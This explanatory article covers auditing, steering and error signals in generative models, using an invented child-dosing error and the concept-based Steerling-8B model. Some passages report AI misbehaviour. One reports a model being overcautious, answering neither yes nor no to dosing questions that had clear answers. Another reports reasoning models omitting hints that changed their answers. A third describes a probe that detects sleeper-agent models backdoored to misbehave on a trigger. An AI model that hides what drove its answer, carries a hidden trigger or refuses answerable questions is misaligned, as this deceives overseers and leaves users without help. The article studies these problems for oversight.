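# Designing generative models that can be audited, steered and know where they are likely to be wrong

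## What is asked of a deployed generative model

A generative model is a computer program that has learned from many examples to produce new ones, such as text, images, computer code or protein sequences. People who use such a model for real work need good output on average, but they also need to trace a particular output to its causes (auditability), correct one behaviour without damaging others (controllability), and learn from the model where it is likely to be wrong (self-knowledge of errors). A model can have any of these properties without the others. Most research on them concerns language models.

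### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first turns each input token into a list of numbers, and a stack of layers then rewrites these lists. In each layer, a position can draw on information from other positions, so the list at the word "dose" comes to reflect which drug and which patient the text is about. The hidden state is the list that the last layer produces at a position, and it represents the text there before the model predicts a token.

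The model also holds a list of the same length for every token in its vocabulary. In the notation of Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, *h* is the hidden state and *W_y* is the list for token *y*. Multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products gives the token's logit, its raw score:

ℓ_y = h · W_y

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Suppose that only two tokens have any real chance of coming next, "1000" with a logit of 6 and "240" with a logit of 3. The gap of 3 gives odds of e³, or about 20 to 1, so "1000" gets roughly 95% and "240" roughly 5%. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, or takes the most likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next position.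 The 95% is the chance that "1000" comes next in the text, not the chance that 1,000 is the right number. Mixing up the two causes a good deal of confusion about model confidence.

Models that write this way, one token at a time from left to right, are called autoregressive. For masked diffusion models, training replaces a random share of the tokens in a passage with a blank marker, the mask, and the model learns to restore the originals from the tokens still visible. To write, the model starts from masked positions and fills them in over several steps. Hidden states and logits play the same role in both kinds of model.

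Two stages of training set the model's weights, the billions of numbers used in all these calculations. In pretraining, an autoregressive model processes a large body of text. At each position, the training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.05 for a probability of 95% and 3.0 for a probability of 5%. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average penalty. This penalty measures how well the model predicts text, but not whether the text is true or whether a person could follow the calculation.

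Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, then reward it for answers that people, other models or automatic checks rate highly. This stage strongly influences how the model responds, including how readily it declines a request and how certain it sounds.

The same demands apply to models that generate images or proteins. If an image generator draws nearly every surgeon as a man, its users will want to know which training pictures cause this and how to change it without spoiling the rest of the image. A laboratory that receives a hundred candidate proteins from a generator can synthesise only a few, and would like to know which candidates are most likely to be wrong.

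### A child's dose

In an invented case, a nurse asks a hospital's language model assistant how much paracetamol to give a four-year-old who weighs 16 kilograms. The assistant answers 1,000 milligrams, an ordinary adult dose, with a stated confidence of 95%. The usual dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram, or about 240 milligrams for this child.

The case is invented but plausible. Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, asked eight models 230 questions about over-the-counter paracetamol and ibuprofen and judged the answers against product labels. The models approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the doses that the labels prohibit. Their overall accuracy ranged from 44.8% to 62.2%, whereas answering "no" every time would have scored 49.6%. Several of the models were small, and none was among the strongest of late 2026, so the figures do not show how well the best current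 systems perform. The figures also cover only adults. Dosing is harder for children, according to *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026), an article on legal liability for medical AI, because the right dose depends on weight, age and maturity, doctors often extrapolate it from the literature on adults, and children's records are scarce in training data. Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026), in *User Beware*, describe a series of cases in which models gave inaccurate and inconsistent dosing recommendations for patients with kidney impairment.

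The hospital now needs to find out what the answer came from, how to correct the behaviour without breaking the assistant's other answers, and whether the model could have flagged this error before the nurse acted on it.

### Auditability, and why logs do not supply it

A model is auditable to the extent that a person can trace a given output to what produced it, with an account that holds up when someone intervenes on the model. Such an account is called an attribution, and holding up in this way is called faithfulness, which has its own exact conditions. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, ask for three kinds of attribution.

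- *Input attribution* measures how far the logit of the output falls when one input token is absent. If the logit of "1000" hardly moves when "four-year-old" disappears, the child's age played little part in the answer.
- *Concept attribution* divides the logit among topics or ideas that a person can recognise, such as adult dosing, and reports whatever is left over as a residual.
- *Training data attribution* retrieves the training documents that most resemble the output in the model's own representation. Madsen and colleagues make no claim that these documents caused the output, which would be much harder to show.

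The findings matter because they lead to different repairs. If the assistant took the age into account but had learned from leaflets written for adults, the hospital might look for better paediatric text. More text of that kind may make no difference if the assistant ignored the age.

Auditing a model takes more than logging, though people often confuse the two. A log of the nurse's conversation would hold the question, the answer, the time and the model version. Investigators need this record because they cannot explain an output that was not kept. But the log would be identical whether the model had ignored the child's age or misused it.

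### Controllability, and why prompts fall short

A model is controllable to the extent that people can change a chosen behaviour and predict the result, including any effect on behaviour they meant to leave alone. For the hospital, a good correction lowers children's doses to the right level without changing adult doses or making the assistant refuse every question that mentions a child. Testing only children's doses would miss unwanted changes elsewhere.

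Adding an instruction to the prompt, such as "Always check the patient's age and weight," gives only limited control over a model. Most current assistants follow most instructions, but a prompt is only more input, and changing it can also affect behaviour the instruction doesn't mention. When Kousar and colleagues told their models to check dose, timing and missing information, the models approved fewer prohibited doses, but some lost accuracy. When they supplied the official drug facts instead, accuracy rose, but the models became more likely to overlook that a question lacked necessary information. Both changes were sensible, and it would have been hard to predict either side effect from the wording of the prompt.

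Prompts can still help. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. Adding a short passage of relevant evidence to each question cut the rate of high-risk errors, those that could plausibly harm a patient, from 12.0% to 2.6%. But clinicians wrote the passages knowing the right answers, so this result is an upper limit on the benefit. Ordinary retrieval from a radiology reference site reduced the rate only to 9.6%. Adding a single distracting sentence to the clinicians' passages raised the rate from 2.6% to 3.5%.

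The alternative is to change the model itself, either by further training or by steering, which edits its internal representations while it is in use. Steering has side effects too, but it is appealing because an edit to a variable for one concept might be easier to target and check than an instruction in English.

### Self-knowledge of errors, and why modesty is no substitute

A model has self-knowledge of errors to the extent that it gives, with each answer, a signal that separates answers likely to be wrong from those likely to be right. The signal may be a written probability, a score that software reads from the model's internals, or a refusal to answer, and each is judged by how well it matches the model's errors.

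The model generates the assistant's "95% sure" by the same procedure as the dose, and nothing in that procedure forces the number to match how often the assistant is right. One wrong answer does not prove the number worthless. Even if the figure is calibrated, meaning that 95 in every 100 answers that carry it are right, five are still wrong, and the child's dose may be one of them. The assistant's other answers are better evidence. If it attaches 95% both to adult doses, which it nearly always gets right, and to children's doses, which it often gets wrong, the figure does not warn the nurse that a child's dose is more likely to be wrong.

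A modest tone helps little, because an assistant that ends every answer with "please consult a doctor" gives the same warning for its best answer and its worst. In the dosing test, GPT-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model, was the best of the eight models at spotting questions that lacked necessary information, catching 78.6% of them. But it was often cautious when the question had a clear answer. For about 37% of the prohibited doses, its most common response over five attempts was neither yes nor no, although the question gave enough information for a no. It also recognised only about half of the permitted doses as permitted.

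A model can also give the same answer every time and be wrong. Wind and colleagues measured confidence by asking each model the same question repeatedly and scoring how far its answers agreed, with 100 meaning complete agreement. Without outside evidence, correct answers averaged 94.9 and high-risk wrong answers 87.8. When the models also received a report from a multi-step search system, their accuracy rose from 73.5% to 78.1%, but the gap between the two confidence scores narrowed, with correct answers averaging 96.8 and high-risk wrong answers 93.0. These scores measure stability, and a model might give a more accurate probability if asked for one. But they show that a nurse who repeats a question and gets the same dose each time has learned little about whether the dose is right.

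### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, sets related but looser requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires that such a system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Under *Article 13*, the organisation using the system must be able to interpret its output, and must receive instructions that state its expected accuracy and the known circumstances that may affect it. *Article 14* requires that human overseers can detect malfunctions, guard against relying too readily on the output, override it and stop the system. *Article 15* requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. None of the four requires a trace to training documents or a probability on each answer, so a system could comply and still give the nurse only "95% sure". According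 to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set those dates in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one of the standards had been published by October, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing. A dosing assistant that qualifies as a high-risk medical device would fall under the later date, which MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* confirms for medical technologies. However, the law firm Osborne Clarke, in *Digital Regulation*, describes a separate Commission proposal under which the high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices.

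### Explaining a finished model, or building one to be explained

Developers can seek all three properties after or during training. A post-hoc method is applied to a finished model that wasn't trained to support it. A model that is interpretable by design has specified attributions built into its computation and is trained for the tests they imply.

To measure how much the child's age mattered, an auditor has to replace "four-year-old" with something else. An ordinary autoregressive model was not trained on sentences with blanks in the middle, so if the logit of "1000" changes, the cause may be the missing age or merely the unfamiliar input. A masked diffusion model was trained on masked text throughout, so a mask is a familiar way to represent missing words. Madsen and colleagues build on this in Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion weights. The distinction is not absolute,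 because developers can also teach a finished autoregressive model to handle masks with a little more training.

Designers can also either look for concepts in a finished model or build them in. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a finished model's hidden states, for instance to detect whether the text concerns a child. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain that information, but the model may not use it when it picks the dose. A concept bottleneck is a layer that makes the model's predictions pass through variables tied to named concepts. No fixed list of concepts can cover everything a generator produces, so designers add a channel for the rest. Confidence estimates can likewise come from a correction fitted to a finished model's scores, or from training that rewards the model for stating its uncertainty accurately.

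Guide Labs has argued most strongly against post-hoc methods. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, its chief executive, Adebayo (2024), compares them to "reading tea leaves". He cites an experiment in which researchers randomised the last layer of an image classifier, and popular methods for highlighting the important parts of a picture still produced plausible highlights. This is a serious objection to those methods, but it does not show that models built for interpretability do better, and Guide Labs makes such models. The technical paper by Madsen and colleagues is more measured. They accept that post-hoc methods can succeed in principle, but object that ordinary training does nothing to guarantee it. They also claim that designing for interpretability covers only the specified attributions, and does not make every part of the network understandable.

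Post-hoc methods have one large practical advantage in that they can be tried on existing models. Guide Labs' recipe starts at pretraining, on the argument that constraints work best while the model is still forming its representations, and few hospitals could commission a model from scratch. But most post-hoc methods need access to the model's hidden states or weights. A hospital that rents its assistant through a vendor's interface usually has neither, and can study only the assistant's input and output text.

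## When an explanation of an output can be trusted

An attribution can look sensible and still be wrong about the model. If a tool highlights "four-year-old" in the nurse's question, most people will accept the result, because a child's age should affect the dose. But the highlight would look just as sensible if the model had ignored the age. To test the attribution, an auditor has to change the input or the model and check whether the output changes as the attribution predicts.

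### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness by this kind of test. They fix a set of interventions, which may act on the input (masking a word) or on the model's internals (lowering a concept's activation), and a tolerance, ξ. A faithful attribution needs both agreement and validity. Agreement means that it predicts the effect of each intervention to within the tolerance:

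|Δℓ_y − Δ̂ℓ_y| ≤ ξ

Here Δℓ_y is the measured change in the logit of token *y* when the auditor runs the model with the intervention, and Δ̂ℓ_y is the change predicted from the attribution alone. The interventions are valid if training has prepared the model for them, so that its response isn't just a reaction to unfamiliar input.

Suppose an attribution implies that the child's age made the adult dose less likely, and that masking "four-year-old" would raise the logit of "1000" by 2. The odds of "1000" against any answer whose logit stays the same would then rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. When the auditor masks the phrase, the logit rises by only 0.3, which raises those odds by a factor of about 1.35. The error is |0.3 − 2| = 1.7, so the attribution fails at a tolerance of 0.5. Hospital staff who relied on it would have concluded that the assistant's answer took strong account of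 the child's age and was still wrong, when the age made little difference.

The 0.3 is informative only if the test is valid. If the model was trained without masked inputs, the mismatch would prove little about the attribution. Faithfulness also depends on which interventions are tested. An attribution that accurately predicts the effect of masking a word may not accurately predict the effect of changing "four-year-old" to "forty-year-old".

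Some researchers use looser tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, lists both the correlation between attribution scores and measured effects and the average size of the errors. A high correlation doesn't guarantee small errors. If every score is seven times too large, the correlation is perfect, but the inequality fails for every sizeable effect. A correct ranking may be enough for an auditor who wants to know which words mattered most, but not for one who has to decide how strong a correction should be.

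### Five conditions for a model built to be explained

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable, for a stated kind of attribution, if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions:

- *Nativeness*: the variables in the attribution are part of the calculation that produces the logit.
- *Agreement*: the inequality above holds.
- *Validity*: the interventions belong to a family that training supports.
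- *Interpretation*: the description attached to each variable is accurate about what the variable encodes.
- *Coverage*: the attributed variables account for at least a set fraction of the prediction, and the attribution lists the rest as a residual.

Nativeness, agreement and validity concern cause and effect, while interpretation and coverage concern meaning. A model can satisfy the causal conditions and still mislead people. In Madsen and colleagues' example, a variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender. An auditor who lowers the variable will see exactly the predicted change in the logit, but will be wrong to think the edit removed only information about sports. Checking logits against predictions will not reveal this problem, which is called leakage.

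The coverage condition is needed because a decomposition can be exact and still leave nearly everything in the residual. By Guide Labs' measure, the concept variables of Steerling-8B account for 89.3% of the logit's magnitude after post-training. That figure includes unlabelled concepts, so it overstates the share a person can read.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe can predict a property from a model's internal representations even if the model doesn't use that information. A flexible enough probe can also score well by fitting noise. One check is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the original's. A large difference suggests that the representations encode the property, though the model may still not use it.

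Amnesic probing addresses that gap. The researcher takes the direction *w* that the probe uses and removes it from the representation *h*:

h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

If removing the "child" direction changes the assistant's dose, the model probably used that direction. An unchanged dose doesn't show that the model ignored it, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the same information may survive elsewhere in the model. Removing the direction may also damage other concepts that overlap with it.

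A sparse autoencoder is a small network used to find concepts in a model without labels. It rewrites each of the model's internal representations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and few active directions, in the hope that each direction will stand for one recognisable idea.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested that hope on artificial data whose true directions they knew. They made 3,200 random directions, mixed about 20 at a time, and trained four autoencoder designs on the mixtures. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all from among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active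 directions for each example, recovered 43%. In an easier test in which every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%.

In real language models nobody knows the true directions, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with versions in which they kept some components at or near random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for the interpretability of their features, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits. Trained features may still mean something, since the partly random versions could learn through their other components. But good scores on these tests are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the variables the language model computes with.

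According to Barez and colleagues, autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features, although frequent and clear features tend to be more stable.

### Gradients, missing words and a trained mask

A gradient measures how fast the logit changes as the input begins to change. Multiplying that slope by the change in input that removes a word accurately predicts the effect of removing it only if the logit changes roughly linearly throughout. If the logit changes steeply at first and then levels off, the predicted change can be 2 when the real one is 0.3. Some gradient methods have worse problems, such as highlights that stayed plausible after a classifier's last layer was randomised.

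Removing a word and running the model again measures the word's effect directly, so agreement is easy to achieve. Validity is harder to achieve, because an ordinary model was not trained to treat common stand-ins for a missing word, such as a list of zeros or a random token, as an absence.

A model trained by masked diffusion has a better stand-in for a removed word, the mask. Guide Labs largely followed the recipe of LLaDA, an earlier diffusion model, to train Steerling-8B. LLaDA's post-training masks only the final answer, but Steerling-8B's also masks words in the user's question, which are the words an auditor will want to mask later.

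Madsen and colleagues define input attribution by replacing a token with the mask, but they compute it by a method called Integrated Gradients. It starts from the mask's embedding, the list of numbers by which the model takes in a token, and moves in *S* small steps to the embedding of the real token. The score is the average gradient along the way, multiplied by the distance:

φ(xⁱ, y) = (1/S) Σₛ (T_xⁱ − T_mask) · ∇ℓ_y(T⁽ˢ⁾)

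Here T_xⁱ and T_mask are the embeddings of the real token and the mask, and T⁽ˢ⁾ is the point reached at step *s*. Averaging over the path avoids relying on the slope at a single point. If only one token moves, the score approaches the exact effect of masking that token as the steps get smaller. The method usually moves all the input tokens together. The scores then add up to the effect of masking the whole input, but one token's score may differ from the effect of masking it alone.

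Madsen and colleagues also say that the model was trained on the states along the path, a claim that seems too strong. Training includes masks and real tokens, but not blends of the two. An auditor can avoid both difficulties by masking tokens directly, though each test then requires one run of the model.

Even a valid mask can understate a phrase's importance when another phrase carries similar information. The model can infer that the patient is a child from either "four-year-old" or "16 kilograms", so each phrase may seem unimportant when masked alone. Masking them together would show how much the model relies on the patient being a child.

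### Written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Madsen and colleagues oversimplify slightly when they say this text fails the agreement condition because training does not tie it to the computation behind the answer. A model that writes from left to right also takes its own reasoning as input to the answer. The problem is that the reasoning may leave out something that affected the answer.

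*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models for such omissions. It added hints towards particular answers to 498 multiple-choice questions and, where a hint changed the answer, checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. The reasoning did so in 39.7% of these cases for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. For hints that exploited a model's tendency to agree with the user, the rate was 53.9%. An earlier study with the same six types of hint found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

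These percentages depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The choice of method could therefore explain small differences between models, but not the gap between 40% and 90%. The percentages also depend on which text the auditor has. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised, but the shorter length of final answers may explain part of the gap.

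Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, examine the links between steps instead. They connect each step to the earlier steps needed to justify it, then measure how much the model's prediction of that step depends on them (D₂) and how much it depends on the rest of the earlier reasoning (D₁). The unfaithful share is D₁ / (D₁ + D₂). In a simplified example, suppose the model gives a step a probability of 5% from the question alone, 20% once the justifying steps are added and 40% with all the earlier steps. The natural logarithm of the probability rises by 1.39 (D₂) and then by 0.69 (D₁), so a third of the dependence is on text that the step does not appear to need.

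Across mathematical and multi-step questions, Liu and colleagues found that unfaithful reasoning was associated with greater uncertainty about the answer, but only weakly or inconsistently with whether the answer was right. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the model followed the reasoning it wrote. The measure of faithfulness also has a validity problem, because reasoning with steps removed is an unusual input.

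Resampling avoids this problem. *Thought Branches* (2025) has the model regenerate the rest of its reasoning from different points to find where a hint begins to shift the answers. The model writes every continuation itself, so the text stays close to what it would normally produce.

### When equally good models have different explanations

A more general objection applies even to a post-hoc explanation that passes every causal test. It runs as follows:

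1. Many models can do a task about equally well. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the standard definition: a Rashomon set contains every model whose loss, or training penalty, is within a small tolerance of the best. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) notes that a new random seed or a resampled training set may be enough to produce another member.
2. Equally good models can have contradictory explanations. According to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), they often give conflicting scores to the same input features. Advice of the form "the decision would change if this were different" often fails when it moves from one model to another.
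3. Ordinary training selects for performance, so chance can decide which of these models, and which explanation, a developer ends up with.
4. A post-hoc method explains the model that happened to emerge. Its explanation may therefore reflect an accident of training, even if it is faithful.

The argument is sound, but how much it matters depends on how the explanation is used. The hospital wants to know why its own assistant answered 1,000 milligrams, and a faithful explanation tells it that even if the cause is an accident of training. The argument matters more when someone draws a lesson about medicine from the explanation, or assumes that next year's version of the assistant will work the same way. Sparse autoencoders add a further problem, because their features can differ between runs even when the model under study stays the same.

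Madsen and colleagues answer the objection by fixing the terms of the explanation before training. Every training run uses the same named concepts, the same mask and the same way of dividing up the logit. This removes some of the arbitrariness, but they acknowledge that the weights still differ between runs. "Adult dosing" might add 3 to the logit of "1000" in one run and 0.5 in another. The unlabelled concepts are even less constrained, because they acquire their meaning during training. A direct test would be to train the same design from several seeds and compare the attributions for identical outputs. Until such a comparison shows stable results, it is safer to claim only that the design fixes the terms of the explanation.

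### What post-hoc methods can still do

Post-hoc methods work on existing models, so researchers can use them on very capable ones. For example, researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

Researchers can also check post-hoc findings causally. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs, copy part of its internal state from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes to match. An auditor could run the dosing question once with "four-year-old" and once with "forty-year-old", then copy over the part of the internal state that a probe has linked to age. If the dose changes accordingly, the model uses what the probe found. Such evidence is usually partial. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit, which is a set of connected components identified in this way, typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a model's behaviour.

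Some jobs don't need a causal explanation. Barez and colleagues describe a probe for "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. MacDiarmid and colleagues built the probe from simple pairs of statements, such as "yes" and "no" in reply to a question about doing something dangerous, without showing it the trigger or the harmful behaviour. It separated triggered from untriggered inputs with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance. The probe was useful as an alarm without anyone having to show that the model used the probe's direction, though a planted trigger may be easier to detect than a fault that arises naturally.

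Even a model that meets all five conditions needs post-hoc methods, because the conditions guarantee answers only to particular queries. In Steerling-8B, the concept module makes up about 4% of the weights and comes after the main stack of layers. Concept attribution could show that "adult dosing" raised the logit of "1000", and input attribution could show which words contributed. Neither would explain how the main layers turned a question about a four-year-old into a strong signal for adult dosing. An auditor would still have to use probes and patching on those layers to find out.

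## Tracing an output to concepts inside the model

An auditor who suspects that the hospital's assistant used adult dosing for a four-year-old would like to find a variable labeled "adult dosing" in the model's calculation and read its value. Ordinary models don't have labeled variables like this, so some researchers build models that do. They started with image classifiers, then built image generators, and now have a language model with more than 33,000 named concepts.

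### From classifiers to generators

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. In a typical example, a network identifies a bird's species from a photograph. One part of the network estimates a list of concepts, such as whether the bird has black wings, and another part predicts the species from that list alone. Each training picture needs concept labels as well as a species label, and training penalises mistakes in both. If the step from concepts to species is linear, the score for a species is a weighted sum, so a user can see how much "black wings" added to it. A user who sees that the network got the wing colour wrong can correct it and get a new prediction.

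No such list is complete for a generator, since hair colour, eye colour and skin tone leave most of a face undetermined, so Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, added a channel for unknown concepts. For each named concept, their layer computes two lists of numbers, w⁺ for a picture that has the concept and w⁻ for one that lacks it, along with a probability ĉ that the concept is present. It passes on a mixture of the two:

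w = ĉ w⁺ + (1 − ĉ) w⁻

A user adds a smile by setting ĉ for "smiling" to 1. Training combines the generator's usual loss with a concept loss, which penalises wrong values of ĉ, and an orthogonality loss, which penalises similarity between the unknown channel and the named concepts. Without the orthogonality loss, the unknown channel could also encode "smiling", and changing ĉ might have little effect.

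Ismail and colleagues put this layer into three kinds of image generator. For each concept, they took 1,000 generated pictures that lacked it, switched the concept on, and used a separately trained classifier to count how many of the new pictures showed it. With 40 facial concepts, the success rate was 23.1% for a generative adversarial network with the layer, compared with 2.9% for the better of two conventional designs, which take the desired concepts as an extra input. The layer also raised the rate from 5.4% to 12.6% for diffusion models and from 5.3% to 15.5% for variational autoencoders. The variables clearly affected the pictures, but even the best of these models failed to add the requested concept more than three-quarters of the time.

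Ismail and colleagues also explained individual pictures by listing the concepts with the highest probabilities. But a concept can have a probability close to 1 and make little difference to the output. An audit needs a measure of how much each concept contributed to the output, which Steerling-8B's design provides. A general language model also needs many more concepts than the 155 in Ismail and colleagues' largest experiment, and a huge amount of text labelled with them.

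### How Atlas labels the training text

Madsen and colleagues built a system called Atlas to produce these labels. They took 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic writing, mathematics and code, and cut them into 44 million chunks, most of them a paragraph or two long. The language model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B tagged each chunk with its topics, purpose and tone, producing about 14 million different tags. Many of these meant nearly the same thing, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog".

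Clustering software then sorted the tags into 80,000 groups by similarity of meaning. Madsen and colleagues dropped about 17,000 incoherent groups, had Mistral name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. Together with some short fixed lists, such as a list of tones, this gave 33,732 labels. They then trained a smaller model to assign the labels and ran it over 1.5 trillion tokens of text.

The labels are noisy. Mistral rated how relevant the assigned concepts were to each chunk, from 1 (absent) through 3 (moderately present) to 5 (central). The smaller model's labels averaged 2.94 on text held out from its training. Madsen and colleagues counted any rating of at least 2 as a success, though a 2 means only a weak or tangential connection. Mistral had also written the tags and named the concepts, so it was partly rating its own work. Human ratings of small samples were about 0.4 points higher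 than Mistral's, which suggests that its ratings were not too high.

Madsen and colleagues also tested whether the concept names mean anything to people. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that are unusually common in text with that label. The measure is called lift:

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

A word that makes up 0.2% of the text labelled with a concept and 0.01% of all text has a lift of 20. Nine people saw only these words and tried to name each concept. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses, were unsure in 27%, and found the words incoherent in 17%. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 or less for names of similar but different concepts.

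Atlas's names therefore fit the words at least as well as human ones do. But the study tested the names against labelled text and did not involve Steerling-8B, so even a perfect result would not have shown that the model's variable for a concept encodes what the name describes.

### How the logit divides up

Steerling-8B's concept module comes between the last layer and the calculation of the logits. It divides the hidden state *h* into three parts:

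h = k̂ + û + ε

The known part, k̂, comes from the 33,732 labelled concepts. The unknown part, û, comes from another 101,196 variables that have no labels during training and acquire whatever meaning is useful. The residual, ε, is the rest.

For each known concept *i*, a small network reads *h* and produces an activation *kᵢ* between 0 and 1. The concept also has an embedding *Kᵢ*, a list of numbers that stays fixed once training ends. The known part is the sum of all the embeddings, each multiplied by its activation, and the module calculates the unknown part in the same way. Because the logit is a product of *h* and *W_y*, it divides up too:

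ℓ_y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

A single known concept adds kᵢ (Kᵢ · W_y) to the logit of token y. If "adult dosing" has an activation of 0.8, and the product of its embedding with the list for "1000" is 5, it adds 4 to the logit of "1000". Lowering the activation to 0.3 would reduce the logit by 2.5, as the attribution predicts, as long as the residual stays fixed. If the software recalculated the residual after the edit, the residual would change by the opposite amount and cancel the edit's effect. From a later stage of training onward, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active at any position, so the list of contributions is short enough to read.

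As Madsen and colleagues note, the three parts add up to the original hidden state, so the module changes nothing in ordinary use. The sum is exact because the residual is whatever the concepts leave out. "Bottleneck" is a loose term for this design because the model's predictions don't have to pass through the named concepts. The split is informative only if training makes the predictions depend substantially on the known part and keeps its labels accurate.

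An auditor should also look at differences between tokens. Suppose a concept called "medicines" adds 6 to the logits of both "1000" and "240", while "adult dosing" adds 4 to "1000" and nothing to "240". "Medicines" tops the list of contributions to "1000", but it has no effect on the choice between the two doses, because the odds depend only on the gap between their logits. The contribution of a concept to that gap is

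kᵢ Kᵢ · (W_1000 − W_240)

which is 0 for "medicines" and 4 for "adult dosing". Guide Labs' own rankings add up each concept's contributions over all the tokens in a chunk. That suits questions about what a passage draws on, but for a wrong number it is better to examine the number itself.

### What each part of training prevents

Steerling-8B's training adds up four losses, each aimed at a different way for the design to fail.

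- *The language modelling loss* penalises wrong predictions of masked tokens. It keeps the text fluent, but would be satisfied by a model that made no use of the labels.
- *The concept loss* penalises activations that disagree with Atlas's labels. Without it, a variable called "adult dosing" could come to stand for anything.
- *The reconstruction loss* trains the unknown concepts to match what is left of the hidden state after subtracting the correctly labelled known concepts. This keeps the residual from carrying most of the prediction.
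- *The independence loss* penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts. Otherwise the unknown concepts could duplicate "adult dosing", and some of its effect would appear under no name.

Atlas labels whole chunks, but activations belong to single tokens. The concept loss bridges the gap by computing the probability that a concept appears at least once among a chunk's masked tokens:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂) … (1 − k_T)

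Three tokens with activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.78. A drawback is that many faint activations can add up to a confident answer. A hundred tokens with activations of 0.02 give 0.87, although no single token expresses the concept. The loss also treats a missing label as proof that the concept is absent, so when Atlas fails to label a concept that is present, the model is trained to miss it too.

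The language modelling loss can make activations differ from their labels, because it rewards the model for putting extra information in an activation such as "adult dosing" if that helps to predict the next word. Madsen and colleagues counter this with teacher forcing, in which the training program replaces the predicted activations with Atlas's labels before the model predicts the next word. The replacement discards any extra information, so it can't improve the prediction. The program replaced the activations every time at the start of pretraining and half the time later. It stopped during mid-training, a shorter stage after pretraining, because a deployed model has no labels to rely on.

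Madsen and colleagues lowered teacher forcing to zero while pretraining a smaller model. Language performance did not drop, but a score for how well the concepts match their labels stayed near 2.6 out of 5, compared with about 3.7 when they kept teacher forcing at half. This is some of the best evidence that the training method matters, and it shows that ordinary performance tests can miss a serious loss of interpretability.

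The independence loss, which penalizes overlap between known and unknown concepts, has been less successful. It fell from 1.907 after pretraining to 1.546 after mid-training, then rose to 2.863 when Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions. The instruction-following version therefore has the most overlap of the three.

### How much of a prediction the labels explain

Madsen and colleagues measure coverage by a concept contribution score. It is the share of the logit's total magnitude that comes from concepts, known or unknown:

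(|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

Suppose that the known concepts contribute +5 to a logit, the unknown concepts −2 and the residual +1. The logit is 4, and the score is (5 + 2) / (5 + 2 + 1), or 7/8. But a very different prediction can have the same logit and the same score:

| | Known | Unknown | Residual | Logit | Concept contribution | Known share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
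| Mostly labelled | +5 | −2 | +1 | 4 | 7/8 | 5/8 |
| Mostly unlabelled | −1 | +6 | −1 | 4 | 7/8 | 1/8 |

In the second row, the labelled concepts count slightly against the token, and unlabelled concepts account for nearly all of its support, so a person reading the labels would learn almost nothing about why the model chose it. The last column shows the known share, which is the same fraction with only |k̂ · W_y| in the numerator. It needs no extra computation because the contribution score already uses all three terms.

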